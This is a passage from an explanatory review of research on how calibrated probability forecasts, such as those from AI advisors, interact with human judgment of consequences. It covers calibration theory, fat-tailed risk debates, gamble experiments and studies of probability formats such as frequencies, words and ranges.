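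A good Brier score doesn't give the same protection. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, imagine an event that happens on half of all days. One forecaster always gives it a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. Another announces either 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of days, for a better (lower) score of 0.20. Each day, a gambler must bet for or against the event. A bet on it wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so the gambler should bet on it whenever its probability is above 10%. With the first forecaster's predictions, the gambler always bets on the event and makes an average of 0.40 a day. With the second forecaster's, the average is only 0.30, despite the better Brier score. The gambler loses money by trusting the forecasts of 0%, because the event happens on 20% of those days, which is still above the 10% threshold.

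Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with bounded scores shares this problem with the Brier score. For any one such rule, some forecasts score as well as the base rate but leave some decision-maker clearly worse off than the base rate would. Calibration rules this out. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a decision-maker who follows the forecasts instead of the base rate loses at most four times the calibration error in total. This guarantee is modest, since the base rate is itself calibrated, and it covers only bounded payoffs.

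Full calibration is also hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a system uses a photograph of a skin lesion to give a probability for each of seven conditions. To check its calibration, a hospital would have to take every combination of seven probabilities the system can produce, find the patients who received it, and count how many had each condition. The data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

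Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement called decision calibration. It starts with a set of loss functions, each of which specifies how bad every combination of action and condition is for some decision-maker. Each loss function has a best rule for turning predictions into actions. A predictor is decision calibrated for the set if, for every loss function and every one of these rules,

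average loss calculated from the predictions = average loss that actually occurs

This guarantees that a hospital whose loss function is in the set can't reduce its average loss by switching to a rule designed for someone else's losses, and that it can calculate its average loss before anyone knows which patients are ill. Zhao and colleagues show that a developer can come close to this for all decision-makers who choose among a limited number of actions. The data needed grow only polynomially with the number of actions and conditions.

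They tested the method on a public set of skin-lesion images. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat. The actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before they adjusted the predictions, and almost equal to it afterwards. The decisions improved only slightly in their tests, so the hospital would mainly have gained a more accurate estimate of the harm to expect.

Kiyani and colleagues later strengthened the case for decision calibration. They consider a cautious decision-maker who knows only that the forecasts meet some calibration standard, and who wants the best average result in the worst case that standard allows. If the forecasts are decision calibrated, the best policy is to act as if they were correct, just as it is under full calibration. Under some weaker standards, the decision-maker should instead act on a more pessimistic version of the forecast.

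Zhao and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold on average over a population, so a hospital can't promise any individual patient a low expected loss. They also assume that the loss function doesn't depend directly on the patient's characteristics. In the clot example it does, so the hospital would need Höltgen's stricter condition, calibration within each group of patients with the same stakes.

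All these results apply to people who care about their average payoff. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that someone who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff instead needs a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The best action is then the one with the highest worst-case payoff across a well-chosen set. For a patient with a 12% risk of a clot, a 95% set has to include both a clot and no clot, so the patient should prepare for the clot and take the drug. An 85% set can leave the clot out, because no clot is 88% likely, and the patient should then decline the drug. The right decision therefore depends on the patient's attitude to risk, even when the probability, B and H stay the same.

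### Prediction and judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. A decision also requires judgment, by which they mean working out how much each outcome is worth under each action. They argue that cheaper prediction can make human judgment more valuable, because people can apply it to many more decisions. According to the substitution claim, this division of labour can fail because people stop exercising judgment once a machine supplies the prediction. That could happen even if judgment becomes more valuable.

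Dominitz and Manski identify when estimating probabilities can be separated from choosing thresholds without loss. If the probabilities are correct and each group has its own right threshold, maximum regret is zero whatever the patients' welfare functions are. A researcher can therefore publish the probabilities, and a doctor can choose the thresholds later without consulting the researcher. If the model is flawed, separating the tasks can increase maximum regret. In one of their computations, a simple linear model had a maximum regret of 0.34 with a 50% threshold, which would have been right for correct probabilities, and 0.30 with a threshold of 30% or 70%. To choose the better threshold, the doctor would need to know how the model was wrong, which can't be learned from the predicted probability alone.

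### Yes-or-no forecasts and extreme losses

The theory so far assumes that an event either happens or doesn't, with fixed values for B and H. But a forecast that a war will kill more than 1,000 people covers both a border clash and a world war. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, has argued for years that this makes yes-or-no forecasts a poor guide to serious risks. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he writes that the difference between the probability of an event and the harm it does can be marginal when extreme values are very rare, as in a bell curve, but becomes large under fat tails, when a few extreme cases account for much of the total harm.

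Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the formula. If K is the threshold in the forecast, such as 1,000 deaths, then

expected loss from events above K = K × P(loss > K) + the sum of P(loss > x) over all x above K

A yes-or-no forecast gives P(loss > K), which is enough for the first term, but the second term depends on the shape of the tail. A common model is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller tail index α means a fatter tail. The table applies this model to a 5% chance of a war with more than 1,000 deaths.

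| Tail index α | Average deaths if there are more than 1,000 | Expected deaths at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1.15 | About 7,700 | About 380 |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite |

Taleb and colleagues estimate that the tail index is below 1 for wars and pandemics. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on disasters larger than any on record. Probability and expected harm can also move in opposite directions. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that fattening the tails of a distribution makes moderately large events less likely but raises their total consequences.

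In 2022, Taleb and two co-authors called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" for using tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to do that. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and the organisers chose questions that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes. Tetlock and colleagues also propose that analysts estimate probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept for each real threat they catch, a division of labour much like the economists'.

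To show the benefit of better forecasting, they draw approximate curves for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of real events, policymakers relying on superforecasters would have to accept alarms in 50% of the cases where nothing happens. With ordinary forecasters, they would have to accept alarms in 67% of those cases. Dominitz and Manski object to such curves in general because the curves leave out how common the event is, which matters a great deal here. If the event happens in 30% of cases, the superforecasters' alarms include about 1.4 false ones for every real one. If it happens in 1%, there are about 59 false alarms for every real one, against 79 with ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting still helps, but policymakers would need a very high benefit-to-cost ratio to justify acting on every alarm. The comparison is also optimistic because it assumes that forecasters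 are as skilled with rare events as with common ones. Tetlock and colleagues expect their methods to improve probability judgments less and less as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before the improvement disappears.

Their best argument is that nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster. Choosing which ones to take seriously requires judging how likely they are, even if no one states the likelihood as a number. Without such judgments, anybody with a frightening enough story about a new technology could have it stopped. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

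Taleb and colleagues respond by asking whether it would make any practical difference to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. According to the threshold formula, that change affects a decision only if the threshold lies between those two figures. A move from 1% to 10% changes the decision for anyone who would gain between 9 and 99 times as much from preparing if a pandemic came as they would lose from preparing if it didn't. That is probably true of many cheap precautions.

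The two sides disagree even about what Taleb and Tetlock's joint 2013 paper said. Tetlock and colleagues say it recognised their approaches as complementary, and Taleb and colleagues say it argued the opposite. Taleb is right mathematically that the chance of passing a threshold can't stand in for the expected loss beyond it. But he and his colleagues overstate the point when they say that skill at predicting the first provides no information about the second. If the shape of the tail stays the same and the average loss is finite, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasts of extreme risks should cover the whole range of possible losses, with scoring rules that reflect what the decision-maker cares about. A single probability for a catastrophic risk therefore leaves out how likely losses of different sizes are, as well as their consequences.

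Even a perfect probability can therefore leave the choice open, but people may still choose well. Some will have the consequences clearly in mind when they read the number. Others may ignore the consequences and still choose correctly because the probability is far from any reasonable threshold. Ignoring the consequences does harm when the probability lies between the right thresholds for different patients, as 12% does in the clot example.

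## Laboratory gambles: how people weigh probabilities against payoffs

In most real decisions, nobody can measure how much weight a person gives to likelihood and to consequences. Gambles make this easier because the experimenter sets the probabilities and payoffs and can change one without the other. Most participants have been students playing for small sums or no money, so the results are better evidence of how people combine probabilities and payoffs than of what a doctor or a minister would decide.

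A simple bet has four parts: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968, reprinted in 2006), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that people attend most to the parts they believe matter most. Someone with very little money, for instance, might look almost entirely at the amount to lose. They also found that probabilities mattered most when people chose between bets or rated their attractiveness, while payoffs mattered most when people put a price on a bet.

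### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If people choose between bets based on the probabilities but price them based on the payoffs, a person could choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets to test this. Here is one pair.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
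|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs and picked the safer bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Only 17% ever chose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet. On average, the students priced the safer bets 7 cents below expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it.

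These preferences could cost a person money. Suppose a man prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4, but would rather play the safer bet. A dealer could sell him the long shot for $7, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4. He would be $3 poorer and own neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic used this cycle to argue with participants in a smaller experiment, in which 14 students played for real money after careful instruction. Eleven still made reversals. Six of them changed some of their answers after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the cycle, and two refused to change anything. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) list several other teams that replicated the reversals.

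Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the high prices to people having to answer in dollars. The amount to win is also in dollars, so people start from the $16 and adjust downward for the risk of losing. The probabilities are in different units, which makes the adjustment difficult, and people usually adjust too little. A choice offers no such starting point. Psychologists later generalized this into the principle of compatibility, under which people give more weight to an attribute when it is on the same scale as the answer. *Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 research report, argues that people often don't have well-defined values to report and construct a preference while answering. Mellers and colleagues instead propose that people's values stay the same but they combine probability and payoff by a different rule for each kind of question.

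The compatibility principle implies that doctors would give extra weight to a percentage on the screen if a hospital form asked them to sort patients into "high risk" and "low risk", and extra weight to the consequences if it asked how much the treatment was worth to the patient. A plain choice between treating and not treating includes neither scale.

Consequences can also strongly affect choices between bets. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The amounts to win made almost no difference. The probabilities varied too little between pairs to compare their effect fairly with that of the losses, but these students were clearly not deciding by likelihood alone.

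### Judging a probability before choosing

Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants always saw the probabilities, so their reversals can't show what happens when an implicit probability becomes explicit. Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993) studied such a change in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality* and found that asking people to judge probabilities first could bias their later decisions and make them worse. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reports that people's estimates in that research were very accurate, so inaccurate estimates are an unlikely cause.

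In a follow-up, *The effect of explicit probabilities on decision weights* (Erev and Wallsten, 1993), participants chose among gambles whose outcomes depended on events in a video game. They could judge from the display how likely each event was.

| Group | What participants saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | The events | Chose |
| Own estimates | The events | Estimated the probabilities, then chose |
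| Actual probabilities | The probabilities instead of the events | Chose |

Payoffs influenced choices less in both groups with explicit probabilities than in the group without them, as the substitution claim predicts. The difference appeared as a stronger reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when a gamble involves gains and seek it when it involves losses. These experiments are the closest early test of the substitution claim.

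A made-up example shows how neglecting payoffs would produce this effect. A player chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5 and a 20% chance of winning $20, each worth $4 on average. A player who looks mainly at likelihood takes the 80% chance, which is less risky. If the amounts are losses, the same player prefers a 20% chance of losing $20 to an 80% chance of losing $5, which is riskier. In a serious decision, this would mean accepting a small chance of disaster to avoid a likely inconvenience.

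Participants who made their own estimates also had a lower expected profit. Unlike users of an AI advisor, they had to produce the probabilities themselves. Producing an estimate takes effort that a person might otherwise spend on the payoffs, and people may feel committed to a figure they worked out themselves. The group that received the actual probabilities is a better match for AI users. Its choices also became less sensitive to payoffs, but Erev and Wallsten report a loss of profit only for the group that made estimates. The match is imperfect because these participants saw numbers in place of the events, while a doctor sees both the 12% and the patient.

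There is also a mathematical reason why payoffs might matter less once probabilities are explicit. In *Precision of probability information and prominence of outcomes*, Honekopp (2003) asked people to rank the six lotteries in each set by attractiveness. The prizes were always exact, but the chances of winning were stated more precisely in some sets than in others. Rankings followed the prizes more closely when the chances were vaguer. Honekopp's modelling showed, however, that this could happen without any change in the weight people gave to probabilities and prizes.

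To see how, imagine a woman who always multiplies the prize by her best guess at the probability.

| | 80% chance of $50 | 20% chance of $100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the probabilities | $40 | $20 | The $50 lottery |
| She has a vague idea and guesses 55% and 45% | $27.50 | $45 | The $100 lottery |

She uses the same method in both rows but picks the larger prize only when her information is vague. The video game players may likewise have been unable to distinguish the odds clearly until they saw the numbers. If so, the numbers changed their perceived risk but not their decision function, which would reflect better information rather than substitution. This explanation fits the group that received the actual probabilities, but it fits the other group less well because a clearer view of the odds should have raised that group's expected profit.

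### An experiment that crosses stakes with probability

Rottenstreich and Kivetz (2006), in *On Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment*, used the same prompt as the video-game study but also varied the stakes. They asked 396 students at the University of Chicago to imagine a loyalty programme at local sandwich shops. Joining cost $2, and members had to buy either 10 or 20 sandwiches to earn either one or two free ones. Half the students estimated their chance of buying enough sandwiches before deciding whether to join, and the other half estimated it afterwards.

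| Sandwiches required | Estimate | Joined for one free sandwich | Joined for two | Effect of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | After deciding | 34% | 60% | 26 points |
| 20 | Before deciding | 42% | 46% | 4 points |
| 10 | After deciding | 54% | 57% | 3 points |
| 10 | Before deciding | 58% | 79% | 21 points |

The average estimate was 44% for 20 sandwiches and 79% for 10, and it didn't vary significantly with the order of the questions, so perceived risk was about the same with and without the prompt, as a test of the substitution claim requires. For 20 sandwiches, thinking about the probability first almost eliminated the effect of the reward, as the claim predicts. For 10 sandwiches, it made the effect much larger. With about 50 students in each group, every figure in the last column has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the opposite directions of the two changes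 are more informative than their exact sizes.

Rottenstreich and Kivetz think most of the unprompted students never considered how likely they were to earn the reward, and instead applied a rule of fairness by which a lot of effort deserves a large reward and a little effort doesn't need one. Students who had estimated a 44% chance could reason that a second free sandwich hardly mattered, because they probably wouldn't earn either. Those who had estimated 79% had good reason to care about it. This is closer to decision theory, in which improving an outcome is worth more when the outcome is more likely.

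An explicit probability can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of stakes, depending on how people would have decided without it. Rottenstreich and Kivetz cite a similar contrast in a 1995 study by Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther. People who were given probabilities used them to choose, while the others relied on arguments about the particular features of each option. If an AI advisor has the same effect on doctors, the result depends on which arguments the probability replaces. Doctors would lose little by ignoring an argument from habit, but a lot by ignoring that a patient lives three hours from a hospital.

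### Probability neglect and the affect gap

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2002 that people may show probability neglect when an outcome arouses strong emotion. A year earlier, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had argued that decisions about emotional outcomes are relatively insensitive to probability. In a 1975 experiment, people waiting for an electric shock had the same heart rate whether the chance of the shock was 50% or 100%.

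Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tested the idea with hypothetical choices between medicines. They first asked students how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of equally effective drugs with different side effects, and between pairs of lotteries in which each side effect was replaced by the amount that student would pay to avoid it.

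Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia.

| Option | As a medicine | As a lottery | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% chance of fever | 15% chance of losing 20 francs | 3.00 francs |
| B | 10% chance of insomnia | 10% chance of losing 25 francs | 2.50 francs |

A student who multiplies each loss by its probability chooses B, while one who ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome chooses A. The medicines and the lotteries are equivalent at the student's own prices, so a student should make the same choice in both. In the first study, with 40 students, the two choices differed 46% of the time. A rule that ignores probabilities best described the choices of 5% of the students for lotteries and 45% for medicines.

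A second study found a smaller gap with pleasant outcomes, such as a sea view or a massage at a hotel. The rule that ignores probabilities fitted 39% of students when they chose between these outcomes and 4% when they chose between equivalent sums of money. A third study returned to side effects, and its 96 students had to click a box to see each piece of information. The rule fitted 21% of students for lotteries and 76% for medicines. But these students still looked at probabilities an average of 4.0 times per choice between medicines, only slightly less often than they looked at side effects (4.5 times). Many of them evidently saw the probabilities but gave them little weight.

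Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, used a more demanding test. They gave 82 students 44 choices between medicines and 44 between lotteries, enough to compare a model in which people ignore probabilities completely with one in which they use probabilities but distort them. Among students who saw only the medicines' side effects, the neglect model best described 31%, the distortion model 29%, and neither fitted the other 40%. For lotteries, the distortion model best described 95% of the same students. Total neglect is therefore probably less common than the earlier 76% suggests, although students were clearly less sensitive to probability when choosing medicines.

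The gap could have arisen because side effects are described in words and sums of money in numbers. To check this, Suter and colleagues showed half the students their own price beside each side effect, which made no significant difference. They also found that people were less sensitive to the probabilities of very upsetting outcomes than to those of mildly upsetting ones, even when all the outcomes were losses of money. Both results suggest that emotion caused the gap, though side effects and money differ in other ways, and a student's price may not capture exactly how bad a side effect would be.

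These experiments count against the simplest form of the substitution claim, because many people decided mainly by how bad the outcomes were even though every option came with an exact percentage. The experiments don't refute the claim, since no group made the same choices without percentages. Seeing a probability might lead people to give a frightening outcome less weight, but still too much. The effect could also differ between the people involved in one decision. A patient who dreads a clot may hardly notice the 12%, while a doctor who sees several such patients a day may focus almost entirely on it.

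### How stakes can change the probability itself

The experiments on medicines treat likelihood and consequences as separate inputs. Weber reviews evidence that people often mix the two, because they allow for the consequences of being wrong. In a study she ran with Denis Hilton, people assigned numerical probabilities to phrases such as "a slight chance". Those who considered themselves as likely to get skin cancer as to have stomach trouble took "a slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it referred to skin cancer.

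Weber explains this by asymmetric losses, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. Overestimating the risk of cancer might lead to a few unnecessary check-ups, while underestimating it might lead to death. When the true figure is uncertain, it can be sensible to lean toward the less harmful error. Weber describes the same behaviour in people who saw several valuations of a used car. They gave more weight to the low ones when acting for the buyer and to the high ones when acting for the seller.

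If the probabilities are exact, people have little room to adjust their beliefs, but they can still adjust how they act on those beliefs. Weber works through a gamble with three outcomes, using a pessimistic weighting that gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

| Outcome | Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 20% | 38% |
| Middle | 20% | 26% |
| Best | 60% | 36% |

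A person with these weights may believe that the best outcome has a 60% chance, yet choose as if it had a 36% chance. Weber cites several studies in which people gave accurate or unbiased probabilities when asked directly, so a distorted choice doesn't imply a distorted belief. Researchers testing the substitution claim therefore have to ask doctors what they believe. If they inferred beliefs from choices, they could record a perceived risk of 20% for a doctor who believes the 12% on the screen and is being cautious.

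Stakes can also push an estimate down. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, examined real gambles, from roulette to submitting papers to scientific journals, and found that the largest rewards were relatively unlikely, so the size of a payoff is a clue to its probability. People who have learned this pattern could reasonably infer that a very large prize is unlikely. Weber notes that people also seem to make the reverse inference, judging how severe an outcome is partly from how rare it is, so a low probability from an AI advisor might make a complication sound worse.

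Yechiam and Aharon, in *The Neuroscience and Psychophysiology of Experience-Based Decisions*, describe a regular finding that people give rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn from experience. A doctor who has prescribed a drug for years without seeing a fatal bleed may have stopped worrying about one. A screen that shows "1%" could make the doctor consider that outcome again, the opposite of what the substitution claim predicts.

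When a probability is described vaguely, though, the stakes can affect a decision by changing how people interpret the probability, which an exact figure prevents. A doctor who hears that a patient has "a slight chance" of a fatal clot may take this to mean a higher probability than "a slight chance" of a minor one, and so treat the first patient more readily without weighing the consequences separately. If a calibrated estimate puts both risks at 12%, severity can affect the choice only if the doctor considers it separately. A doctor who has never had to do that might treat the two patients alike, even though the doctor's decision function hasn't changed.

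## Experiments on probability formats: percentages, frequencies, words and ranges

A hospital can show the same risk of a clot as 12%, as 12 in 100 patients, as "unlikely" or as a range from 8% to 17%. Experiments on formats keep the underlying risk the same, so if people act differently, the format must have changed the risk they perceive or their decision function, meaning how they act on that perceived risk. The substitution claim predicts a change in the decision function. Few experiments measured both beliefs and choices.

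### Percentages and frequencies

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists sometimes have to decide whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) surveyed such clinicians using summaries of hospital cases. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes the best-known result. Clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient, Mr Jones, in one of two equivalent wordings.

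| Estimated risk of violence | Clinicians who refused to discharge him |
|---|---|
| 20 of every 100 patients similar to Mr Jones | 41% |
| A 20% chance for patients similar to Mr Jones | 21% |

Follow-up studies suggested that a percentage led people to imagine one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while a frequency made them think of the violent patients among the hundred, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

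If this explanation is right, a percentage can make a bad outcome less vivid without changing its likelihood, which is close to what the substitution claim predicts. But every clinician saw a number, so the percentage may have had no effect, and the frequency may have made people more fearful than they would have been with no number. Clinicians who read the frequency also rated the patient as more dangerous, but "dangerous" can mean that violence is likely or that it would be severe. The experiment didn't establish whether Mr Jones should have gone home. Slovic and Monahan (2013) report response rates of 28%, 43% and 47% for the three survey rounds in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*, so most people who received the surveys didn't reply.

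*Communicating Violence Risk* tested the imagery explanation on 226 clinical psychologists by varying both the probability format and how vividly the assessment described the violence. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made the psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. The effect may also depend on skill with numbers. Peters, in *Numeracy and risk perception*, describes a small experiment in which less numerate people rated Mr Jones's risk at 2.5 on average after reading "10%" and 3.7 after reading "10" of every 100. More numerate people gave almost the same rating either way (3.9 and 3.8), perhaps because they converted one format into the other.

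Research on patients and the public gives less reason to expect a difference between percentages and frequencies. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on how people without medical training respond to health probabilities. It found strong evidence that "10%" and "10 in 100" seem equally likely. But those comparisons didn't measure worry, and the two findings on behaviour disagreed, so a frequency could make an outcome more frightening without making it seem more likely. The exception is "1 in 10", which people usually perceive as more likely than "10 in 100".

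The clinicians' survey also found that estimates of risk depended on the answer scale. Clinicians judged the same patients less likely to be violent when the scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. They also gave lower estimates when asked for frequencies than for probabilities. An earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found a similar dependence on the scale and concluded that people did not hold a consistent numerical probability in mind. An experiment on substitution should therefore measure perceived risk on the same scale in every group and treat the answers as approximate.

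### Natural frequencies and the Ben-Shlomo trial

Frequencies are also useful when people must combine several pieces of information, as doctors do after a diagnostic test. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial of this with 874 doctors, nearly all practising in the United Kingdom. The hypothetical patient was 35 and had a 50% chance of "Green syndrome", a disease the researchers invented so that doctors could not rely on experience or guidelines. Without treatment, the disease carried a 5% risk of needing a wheelchair within 20 years. Treatment was effective but cost £30,000, and it caused hair loss in 30% of patients and jaundice in 10%. A brain biopsy would make the diagnosis almost certain but could cause harm.

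Debbie then had a positive blood test. The test had a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it detected 60% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly cleared 90% of people without it. Her new probability of disease was

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Natural frequencies replace this formula with counts from one group of people. Of 1,000 patients like Debbie, 500 have the disease, and 300 of them test positive. Of the 500 without it, 50 test positive. So 300 of the 350 positive tests are correct, or 86%. The counts already include how common the disease is, which people often forget when they work with percentages. If only 50 of the 1,000 had the disease, there would be 30 correct positives and 95 false ones, and a positive test would mean a 24% chance of disease.

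All the doctors read the test's sensitivity and specificity. One group received only this text. Another also received a nomogram, a chart on which a straight line through two known values gives the answer. A third also received a probability-modifying plot, whose curves convert the probability before the test into the probability after it. The last group also received a tree of natural frequencies.

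| Format | Correct probability | Treat | Order a biopsy | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12% | 56% | 31% | 12% |
| Nomogram | 26% | 58% | 29% | 12% |
| Probability-modifying plot | 40% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| Natural frequencies | 35% | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The better formats roughly tripled the share of correct answers, but most doctors still got the probability wrong. In the natural-frequency group, 84% correctly said that 300 patients with a positive test had the disease, but many of them evidently failed at the last step, dividing by 350 to get the probability.

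The effect on treatment was smaller. The odds of choosing treatment were 1.49 times as high with the plot as with text alone, and 1.43 times as high with natural frequencies, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues compared doctors who had given similar probabilities, the ratio for the plot fell to 0.99. The plot therefore seems to have affected treatment by changing how likely doctors thought the diagnosis was, not by changing their threshold for treating, although the researchers' summary describes the effect as an influence on "the threshold for treatment".

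That is the pattern one would expect from better information. The evidence is weaker for natural frequencies, where the ratio fell only to 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.94, which is compatible with either no remaining effect or a substantial one. The comparison also relies on the doctors' own estimates, which the trial did not randomize. Because every doctor considered the same disease and the same side effects, the trial can't show whether any format made doctors more or less responsive to the stakes.

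The benefit of natural frequencies varies across other studies. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, when the figures in a problem matched data participants had experienced, 39% solved it with frequencies and 14% with probabilities. When the figures did not match, the rates were 9% and 2%. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior* found no benefit in problems about internet security, where about 15% of people gave the right probability in either format.

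Making a probability easier to understand doesn't always change the decision. *Too Worried to Judge* compared written frequencies with icons, which show a probability as a number of marked symbols. Participants found the icons easier to understand, and the format affected how likely they thought disease was, but it had no significant effect on their treatment recommendations. They recommended treatment more strongly for breast cancer than for hypertension (about 7.3 against 5.6 on the rating scale), even though they thought breast cancer was less likely. They also rated it as more severe. The two cases may have differed in other ways, but participants were not deciding by likelihood alone.

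### Words and numbers

Outside national security, much of the research comparing words with numbers is about the side effects of drugs. European guidance uses the word "common" for side effects that occur in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, but people who read the word tend to estimate a much higher rate. *Words or numbers*, a meta-analysis, combined ten studies that measured these estimates. For common side effects, people who read verbal descriptions gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who saw numbers. For rare side effects, the difference was about 10 points.

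Numbers don't guarantee accurate beliefs either. Depending on the study, only 9% to 50% of people who saw a number later gave the correct probability, so a researcher can't assume that doctors who have seen "12%" believe the risk is 12%.

Verbal probabilities also affected people's intentions more than numerical ones did in eight of the ten findings that Ancker and colleagues considered credible enough to count. For example, people were less willing to take a drug when its side effects were described as "rare" than when they were said to occur in 0.1% of patients. This is again what better information would produce, because a number that corrects an exaggerated fear should make people more willing to take the drug, even if they care about the side effect as much as before. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people made more accurate estimates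 from words and numbers together than from words alone.

The choice between words and numbers seems to matter less in gambles, where the payoffs are shown. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, describe a 1988 experiment in which David Budescu and colleagues expressed the chances of winning as numbers, as shaded parts of a circle or in phrases such as "very likely". People priced the gambles about the same in all three formats. *ERP Correlates of Verbal and Numerical Probabilities in Risky Choices* reports similar results for choices by 25 people.

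| Level of probability | Risky choices with words | Risky choices with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% | 13% |
| Medium | 76% | 76% |
| High | 92% | 99% |

These results are evidence against the idea that precision alone distracts people from the payoffs. But the evidence on prices is weaker than it looks, because pricing a bet already draws attention to the payoffs, and precision did matter when Honekopp's participants ranked lotteries instead.

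Even an exact percentage can be unclear if it doesn't state the group and period it covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, criticises the statement "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't identify the group. "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" gives the group and the period. A doctor who sees "clot risk: 12%" needs the same details, since a 12% risk over a month and a 12% risk over a lifetime call for different decisions.

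### Single figures and ranges

An AI advisor could show a range instead of a single figure when the evidence behind a probability is thin, but developers might worry that this would make people trust the system less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on how showing uncertainty affects trust, including one on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

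| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it. The verbal warning reduced trust in both the number and its source, although the second experiment did not replicate the effect on the source. Varying the width of the range in that experiment made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People may not have known whether a range of 142,000 was wide or narrow for unemployment.

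Most of these figures described the present or the past, not the chance of a future event. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested a figure closer to a medical risk. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in the people who produced it. A further study that included projected deaths had similar results.

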